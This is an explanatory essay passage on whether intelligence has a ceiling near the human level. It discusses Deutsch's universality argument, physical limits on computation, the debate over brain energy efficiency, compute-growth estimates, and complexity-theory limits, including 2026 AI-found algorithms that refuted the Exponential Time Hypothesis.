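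Other critics reject the weighting or the idea of a single total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that the formula assumes performance in very different environments can be compared and added up. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, each may have its own ceiling, and people may be near some ceilings and far from others. Genewein and colleagues accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in our world.

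Legg and Hutter also leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who instead thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On Chollet's view, an AI that needed a thousand times more examples than a person to reach the same level of skill would be less intelligent. The Legg-Hutter view seems more useful for thinking about superintelligence, since an inefficient AI that designs better drugs than any human team has still outperformed those teams. Efficiency then determines how many such AIs people can afford to run.

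### The universality argument

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are already at the ceiling in one respect, because they can understand anything that can be understood. In his view, machines might think faster and remember more, but they could never have an idea that was permanently beyond us. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't surpass our understanding in the way we surpass that of chimpanzees, and the strongest form of quality superintelligence is impossible.

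Deutsch gives his reasons in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. Brains can do this too, since a person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step. So the brain's hardware is limited only by its speed and memory, and technology can extend both.

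The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage from the book quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. In the interview he also considers whether some ideas might need a special piece of brain that we don't have. He argues that any such piece would work by exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.

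Running an AI by hand is a good test of this argument. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 does about 140 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, a person would need about 4,400 years to produce one token. But a person who lived long enough could, in principle, produce the same text as the model, as Deutsch's argument requires.

But that person needn't understand any of it. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that the understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together. Someone who spent a million years simulating a superintelligence might learn nothing except how to follow instructions. Deutsch's conclusion therefore requires that people be able to grasp another mind's ideas, not just carry out its steps.

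What people can understand depends on the brain's software, and universal hardware doesn't guarantee good software. An old laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it understands nothing about quantum theory. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. On his account, an ape fails to understand physics because it has the wrong program. Our program might have gaps too, and we might not be able to notice them.

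Deutsch replies that the ability to create explanations doesn't come in degrees. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, counters that a cat which has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump at the handle, as if testing a theory. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, human creativity could also be limited, though at a higher level. Deutsch attributes the cat's behaviour to a very sophisticated inherited program and says that cats can't do typically creative things such as telling a story. Even if he is right about cats, it doesn't follow that human creativity has no limit.

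Patel also mentions a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, apart from people with brain damage, they could learn the subject, though some would first have to absorb much of a different culture. This makes his claim hard to test, because whenever someone fails to understand something, he can say they lacked the background or weren't motivated enough to learn it.

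### Truths that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that some truths may be impossible for people to know. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he argues that people can't know what it is like to be a bat, because that would take experiences like a bat's, which thinking can't supply. If he is right, this is a real limit, but it would apply equally to a superintelligence that lacked those experiences. McGinn adds that giving a person the experience of echolocation could remove the limit. Deutsch says much the same about a person born without the part of the brain needed for love.

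McGinn still doubts that any mind could be vastly more intelligent than ours, because he thinks there is a limited amount to know, including in logic. He compares reality to checkers, where even a brilliant alien couldn't be enormously better than a good human player. He guesses that people are already about nine-tenths of the way to the upper limit of intelligence.

His examples are weak evidence for this. He includes chess among the subjects in which aliens would probably not be much better than people, but computers have beaten the best human players for decades. Knowing a subject's rules isn't enough, because rules that are easy to learn can have almost inexhaustible consequences. People have known the basic rules of logic for a very long time, yet in 2026, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI runs produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs written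 in a formal language.

### What is possible in principle and in practice

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what people can do in practice. His example is finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, which in some cases would take us longer than the age of the universe. Similar limits might apply to understanding. At the champion's pace that Zheng and Meister used to estimate human memory, a person would need more than 3,500 years to memorize the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 70B.

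The best reason to be optimistic about human understanding is that good explanations are usually much shorter than the facts they explain. Nobody has to memorize the position of every planet to understand gravity. But we don't know that everything worth understanding has a short explanation. If the shortest adequate explanation of some disease took up 100 gigabytes, nobody could learn it in a lifetime. A group could divide it up, as engineers do with an aircraft, but no one person would understand the whole. A machine with enough memory could use all of it at once.

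Even if Deutsch's conclusion is correct, it doesn't refute the speed argument. He agrees that machines could have more speed and memory than people, and speed superintelligence depends on those advantages. If a society of digital scientists did a thousand years of research every year, people might be able to understand any one of its discoveries, given time, but they would keep falling further behind.

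Deutsch expects people to keep up by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that this would be easy. The owner of a digital mind can move it to faster chips as soon as they are available, but nobody knows how to make a living brain run even twice as fast. Until someone finds out how, digital minds could stay far ahead of us even if we could, in principle, understand all their thoughts.

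## Physical limits on computation

Machines also have limits on speed and memory. The laws of physics set some of these limits, and no design could exceed them. Others come from the materials and methods that brains and current chips use, and a different design might avoid them.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

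kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before erasure the bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The information can't disappear, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

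Present chips use vastly more energy than Landauer's minimum. Based on figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for one 16-bit operation. That is enough energy to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

Chips can't close all of that gap while staying fast, because the classic calculations assume an extremely slow process. Wolpert and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", which must work quickly and under tight constraints.

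Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it takes in two bits and returns one, so its inputs can't always be worked out from its output, while a NOT gate loses none. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, so computation requires no minimum energy in principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd mentions working reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that physicists in his field regard reversible computation as a non-starter. In practice, then, Landauer's bound limits the kind of computer that people know how to build at scale.

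### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a physical system can change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that a system with average energy E can pass through at most

4E/h

distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. One joule allows 6 × 10^33 changes a second. Hans Bremermann had earlier reached a similar limit by a different argument, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter.

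Lloyd applied the newer formula to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), it would do 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more parts would make each part slower but leave the total unchanged.

Energy and size also limit memory. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

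2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in one litre, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd calculated what the laptop's contents could actually store and got a much lower figure, 2 × 10^31 bits. Even this is more than 10^16 times the 50 terabytes that might describe all the synapses in a human brain.

Nobody expects to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors alone could use 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described theoretical systems that compute arbitrarily fast with a given amount of energy, and argued that a firm speed limit also requires limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

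Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter are more useful. If each of the roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit, and each bit could change 10^15 times a second, the computer would do 10^40 operations a second. The main obstacle would be heat. If every operation erased a bit, the machine would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, over a hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth.

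One kilowatt, a realistic power supply, could erase 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second at Landauer's minimum. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match a human brain. If each operation erases ten bits, one kilowatt could therefore run 35 million such brains. So the physical limits on computation are far above the human level.

### Why very fast minds must be small

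No signal travels faster than light, so a mind's size limits how quickly its parts can work together. Suppose signals take 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. A mind of the same kind running a million times faster has only 10 nanoseconds for the same crossing, and light travels 3 metres in that time. If the mind is wider than that, its opposite sides can't coordinate as well as the two sides of a brain do.

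| Speed compared with a person | Time for a signal to cross | Maximum width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1 million | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 1 billion | 10 picoseconds | 3 mm |

These widths are generous by the standards of present machines. Light could travel 300 metres in the microsecond that neighbouring AI chips take to exchange a message, so almost all of that delay comes from the equipment, which engineers can improve.

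The speed of light matters more for very large minds. Light takes 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, so signals would take about four times as long to cross a single mind that size as to cross a brain. Such a mind could still think quickly about anything that one small region could handle alone.

Even in a machine as small as Lloyd's laptop, each bit could change about ten billion times while light crossed from one side to the other, so distant parts would have to work almost independently. Shrinking the machine would shorten the delay, but Lloyd found that its parts would work fully in step only if it collapsed into a black hole.

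### Why brains may be near their own limits

Brains have much tighter limits because of what neurons are made from. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes three: noise, wiring and energy.

Neurons signal using ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open or shut by accident. A neuron's signal is reliable because it depends on many channels at once, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would do so more than 100 times a second.

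Signals have further to travel in a bigger brain, and speeding them up with thicker axons takes a lot of energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. At that rate, signals ten times as fast would need axons a hundred times as wide. The brain already uses 20% of a resting body's energy, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight, and communication accounts for 80% of the energy used in the human cortex.

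Evolution has made some brains more efficient. In most mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, but primates' neurons stay small. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from further growth, but doubts that there is a hard limit like the speed of light.

These limits on brains don't apply to silicon. Signals in a chip's wires travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and a computer can be as big as a building. Engineers can also replace a part that has reached its limit, whereas evolution has to keep modifying neurons. In the early 2000s, the chip industry expected leakage through idle transistors to become the main use of power within the decade. According to Ho and colleagues, that didn't happen, and a new transistor shape that became popular in the 2010s leaked orders of magnitude less current.

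### The dispute over brain efficiency

The brain probably uses far more energy than physics requires for its computation, which would leave engineers room to improve on it after they matched it. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, and a rough calculation supports him. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second and each erases ten bits, Landauer's limit puts the minimum power for erasing those bits at about 30 millionths of a watt. The brain uses at least 10 watts, over 300,000 times as much.

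Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argued that this comparison is badly misleading. A bit with only Landauer's minimum energy is useless, because random heat flips it about half the time. A reliable bit needs about 50 times more energy. Cannell also counted the energy used by wiring, treating a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assuming that every tile uses a bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. The brain's wiring needs about 1 watt by this method. Its synapses, which he treats as devices that multiply signals, need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain would then use no more than about ten times the minimum energy.

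The forum user DaemonicSigil gave the most direct reply in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A reliable bit does have to hold more energy, but a computer can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication, while DaemonicSigil puts the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less.

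Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit as heat, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently. That claim is much weaker because it covers only one kind of machine, and future engineers might build another.

Critics also found problems with the narrower claim. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best objections from a contest that Cannell helped to fund. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere almost at once, so it makes no sense to treat the wire as a chain of separate bits that copy each other. Another entrant, spxtr, worked through the case of a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt going in, it loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is

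0.906 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 10^5) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules

per bit per millimetre, where 10^5 is the cable's length in millimetres. Cannell's lower bound was 10^-14, well over a hundred times higher.

A thick cable can't replace the microscopic wires in a chip, and spxtr agreed that those typically use about as much energy as Cannell said. But the example shows that this energy use comes from engineering constraints, not from a law of physics. The contest's organizer, who described himself as a layman on the subject, had given a talk presenting Cannell's view but came to think the tile model was "likely invalid". The physicist Jess Riedel had reached a similar conclusion about the brain two years before Cannell wrote. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit.

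Even if Cannell were right about the brain's energy use, AI could still become superintelligent, because it doesn't have to run on 10 watts. In the discussion below *Brain Efficiency*, one commenter compared brains with birds, which use very little energy per mile. Aircraft use far more energy but cross the Atlantic much faster. An AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $8,800 a year, less than most workers in a rich country earn.

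Large populations of such AIs would be harder to power. A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculated that the world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That limit still allows many more AI researchers than there are human ones.

Very fast minds are also possible on Cannell's own figures. He estimated that a machine as efficient as the brain, but a million times faster, would use 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt data centre could power a hundred of them. He objected that a brain-sized machine using that much power would get hotter than the surface of the Sun. A commenter replied that the cooling surface can be much larger than the computer. Water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts as it warmed from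 freezing to boiling.

Cannell expected better hardware and software to eventually support as many as a trillion brain-scale AIs. He argued mainly against the possibility that an AI could become vastly more capable overnight on the computers it already has. His argument also depends on the less certain claim that the brain's learning methods are hard to improve on, because a brain might do all its operations efficiently even if most of them were unnecessary for thinking.

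### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, estimates how much further effective compute could grow through better software, better chips and more chips. It leaves aside laws, costs and human choices, and Forethought presents it as a rough note.

Forethought estimated how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. Learning over a human lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOPs, or 10^15 a second for about 30 years. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10^29 FLOPs. If each of those computations were as useful as one in a human brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, leaving room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement.

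People aren't the upper limit either. They spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they experience teaches them nothing new, and their brains evolved under biological constraints. Forethought cites an estimate that removing these limitations would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of about 12.

The second part of this estimate has much weaker support than the first. People show that a mind can learn with 10^24 FLOPs, if that is what their brains use, but no known system has learned ten million times more efficiently than a person. The first part is uncertain too. If the brain does 10^17 operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the gap between people and the model shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. People also start with whatever evolution has built into their brains, which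 the calculation leaves out.

Forethought uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the energy efficiency of chips can improve by about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) within present technology. It uses Landauer's limit to estimate how much a different technology might add. Under that limit, one joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Present chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 OOMs of improvement. Forethought reports this as 6.

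Ten erasures per operation is very optimistic. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a 4-bit operation makes 30 to 3,000 transistors switch, and that each switch uses at least ten times Landauer's minimum. Their most optimistic figure for transistors alone, adjusted to 8 bits, is about a hundred times lower than Forethought's. To reach a gain of six orders of magnitude, engineers would have to find a very different way to build computers.

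For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply by another factor of 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add 9 more orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is the hardest to believe. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, so people would have to cover most of the planet's surface with solar panels. The problem with the larger figure is communication delay. Light takes over 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers spread around the Sun could run an enormous number of minds but couldn't work together as one fast mind.

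Forethought adds the three estimates to get 23 OOMs without leaving Earth. The table compares this with a total based on more cautious assumptions.

| Source of improvement | Forethought | More cautious | What the cautious figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3 | The brain does 10^17 operations a second, and no AI learns more efficiently than a person |
| Chips | 6 | 2 | Present technology reaches its limit and nothing replaces it |
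| Production | 5 | 2 | AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, with no increase in supply |
| Total | 23 | 7 | |

The cautious total is still a factor of ten million, though nobody knows how much capability that would add. A critic who argues for a ceiling on intelligence near the human level would have to show that more computation stops helping or that people will never manage to provide it, because a shortage of possible computation can't justify a ceiling that low.

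### The limits of present chips

Much nearer limits might slow progress over the next few decades. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the standard type of transistor circuit, and estimated the least energy that one operation could use:

energy = QN + CLNV²

The first term covers the transistors, where Q is the energy to switch one and N is the number that switch. The second covers the wires between them, where C is the capacitance (the ability to hold charge) of each metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. Sending one bit off a chip already takes 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, compared with about 0.15 trillionths for a 16-bit operation. Shrinking the transistors shortens the wires, but the capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

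Using a plausible range for each quantity gives a central estimate that CMOS chips can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. Efficiency has been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, optical links and chips that compute inside memory, so it is an upper limit for only one type of hardware. Energy is also not yet the main expense. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Energy will matter more if chips become cheaper.

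A more serious problem for speed superintelligence is that transistors have stopped getting faster. Constantin (2023), in *The Transistor Cliff*, notes that clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, have been flat since 2004. Smaller and more efficient transistors let a company do more work in parallel, and so run more copies of a digital mind, but they don't make each step faster. The most efficient chips may even be slower, because lowering the voltage saves energy but makes transistors switch more slowly.

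Constantin's forecasts also show that an engineering limit can easily mislead forecasters. She reported predictions that manufacturers would run out of ways to shrink transistors around 2030. In her most pessimistic scenario, slow memory would limit growth in training computation to a factor of 3 by 2030 and 17 by 2040, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. A model's name is weak evidence of how much computation went into it, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. Companies bought many more chips, each with its own memory.

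*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argued that hardware gains are running out. Some of them certainly can't continue for long. Chips have become faster at AI partly by using less precise numbers. Ho and colleagues reasoned that going from 16 bits to 4 can make an operation up to 16 times more efficient, but the number of bits can then be halved only twice more. However, their estimate of a 200-fold improvement compares chips at equal precision, so it doesn't depend on further cuts in precision.

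Human-level AI may not require better chips, since by Carlsmith's central estimate current ones already do enough arithmetic, but engineers still lack the program for it.

Hardware improvement is also the smallest of the three trends behind the growth of effective compute. If chips stopped improving but spending and algorithms continued on their current trends, growth would fall from about 11 times a year to 7.5. Spending can't rise 2.5 times a year for long, and if it stopped growing too, better algorithms alone would triple effective compute each year. Algorithmic progress might also slow down, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by then.

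## Limits from computational complexity and logic

Some problems require work that grows so fast with their size that a machine a million times faster can handle only slightly larger cases. There are also questions that no program can answer at any speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh gives such limits as one of several reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will far surpass ours. These limits apply to anything that computes, but to support the ceiling argument they would have to take effect near the human level.

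### Problems that outgrow any computer

In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, the science journalist 许 (2026) describes a famous example, 3-SAT, as a puzzle about switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether all the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied. Many problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

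Checking a proposed answer is easy, since it only means going down the list of rules. Finding one seems to be much harder. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has three terms for this contrast:

- P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3.
- NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT belongs to NP.
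- A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard too.

Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but nearly all specialists believe they are. If they are right, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time.

A method that tries every setting of n on/off switches takes 2^n steps. A millionfold speedup lets it handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. The table compares this with slower kinds of growth.

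| Steps needed | Largest n with 10^18 steps | Largest n with a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^18 | 10^24 |
| n^2 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| n^3 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 2^n | 59 | 79 |

A million copies of a mind that divided the search perfectly could also handle only 20 more switches than one copy could. Even if Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" had been running since the Big Bang, it could have tried every setting of only about 227 switches. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson compares gaps of this kind to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

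A better method can help more than a faster machine. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, but the best known method takes roughly 2^(n/2), so 10^18 steps are enough for 119 numbers instead of 59. Exponential growth therefore weakens the case for speed superintelligence more than the case for quality superintelligence, since a better mind might find a better method.

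### What logic rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it inside a second program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". The test would then give the wrong answer for the second program in both cases.

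Turing's theorem allows for a program that answers correctly in many cases and gives no answer in the rest. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever gives a wrong answer. The theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that people have nonetheless understood most well-designed programs. Similarly, an AI couldn't have a test that picks out every improved successor from all possible programs, but it might build successors of a kind it can analyse. Fortnow adds that nobody understands neural networks this well, so today's AI systems would not be easy to analyse.

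Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, it can't prove its own consistency, and there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can always add axioms to settle such a statement, so the theorems don't identify any truth that is unprovable in every system. The stronger system will still have other statements it can't settle.

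Few logicians accept the argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorems place people above machines. Lucas and Penrose claimed that for any machine that proves theorems by fixed rules, a person can see the truth of a statement the machine can't prove. But the person would have to know that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for rules as complicated as those of a whole mind. Without their argument, Gödel's theorems give no reason to think machines would stop at the human level.

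Gödel saw that the length of proofs might matter more in practice. In a 1956 letter that Aaronson quotes, he asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The machine could always find out eventually by checking every possible string of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation first. Gödel wrote that a machine that needed only about n or n^2 steps could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His question is essentially the P versus NP problem. AI found hundreds of new proofs in October 2026 without such a general method, though Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

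### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, three boxes may each hold a prize, with all eight arrangements equally likely. A player who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, whichever boxes she picks, even if she chooses the second after seeing inside the first. Strategy can't help because she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one.

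Under the general theorem, any two search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert proved similar results for learning from examples. Together, these results rule out a method that is best in every conceivable world. But a Nobel Prize winner would also do no better on that average than someone who guesses at random, so the results don't show that general intelligence is impossible, as critics sometimes conclude. They also can't show that people are near a ceiling, because people do no better or worse than anything else on that average.

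Events follow no pattern in almost all the worlds that go into the average, but ours has regularities. Tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, and a drug that helps one patient often helps similar patients. A mind that makes good use of such regularities can outperform another at nearly everything people care about. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight for much the same reason. The theorems do support a narrower objection to the speed argument, that a mind can't rely on speed to make up for assumptions that don't suit the world.

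### Hard problems in practice

Computational complexity limits people as much as machines, so by itself it doesn't imply that the limit on intelligence is near human level. But a machine's lead could still be small on problems where the work grows exponentially with the problem's size. If finding a good drug required trying every combination of n components, a mind a million times faster than ours could handle only about 20 more components than we can in the same time.

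Few useful problems seem to be like this, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of the cases people meet are easy. Fortnow notes that existing tools can often solve practical cases of 3-SAT and of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a list of cities), or at least find a good approximation. In his view, a proof that a problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try another approach. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what people could do with a fast method for all of NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. Codes are an exception because their designers choose hard cases.

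Good approximations also limit how much a better mind could gain. If a delivery company's software already finds routes within 2% of the shortest, even a perfect planner could shorten them by no more than 2%. The existing routes are so good that the difficulty of finding the shortest ones hardly matters. A superintelligence would gain much more where existing answers are poor, or where nobody has yet worked out what problem to solve.

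### Three hypotheses that AI refuted

Most claims that a particular problem is hard depend on unproven assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that researchers couldn't be completely confident in the stronger assumptions but were unlikely to disprove them soon. In *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024), Beame still considered it a reasonable conjecture that problems like 3-SAT take exponential time. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several of these assumptions.

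The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It is the claim that there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs fewer. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. A model at OpenAI found a similar result independently. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is

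2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant multiplier. As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis. It also refutes a stronger version, known as SETH.

A complexity formula describes how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows as problems get larger and larger, but it may be a poor guide to problems of realistic size. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10,000, although theorists class the first as inefficient and the second as efficient.

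The new 3-SAT algorithm shows how large the difference can be. If the hidden multiplier is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the formula gives no gain over trying every setting until there are more than 65,536 switches. The exponent falls to half of n only at 2^256 switches, or about 10^77. This comparison also favors the new algorithm, because older algorithms already beat trying every setting. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method used in working 3-SAT programs. That method derives a new rule from each dead end to avoid repeating it.

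The improvement also doesn't carry over to every problem in NP. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT requires so many switches that solving the translated version would take longer than using existing methods on the original. Fortnow says the new result doesn't come close to the advance needed for fast enough algorithms for all of NP.

So the refutation won't improve any timetable, but it affects the ceiling argument. For 27 years, the hypothesis was one of the clearest candidates for a limit on how well any mind could do. The main evidence for it was that nobody had found a faster algorithm, but it turned out that one existed and was hard for people to find. Other supposed limits that rest on the same kind of evidence deserve less confidence too. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that many of them could still be true.

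The other two hypotheses were disproved by tiny margins. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n^3 steps. Researchers had failed for decades to lower either exponent, and many assumed that nobody could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

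For 3SUM, this saves a factor of n^0.0008. With a billion numbers, the saving is less than 2%, and halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. Any extra overhead in the new algorithm would cancel the gain at every realistic size.

Claude discovered the key algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers so that it calculates only the needed entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

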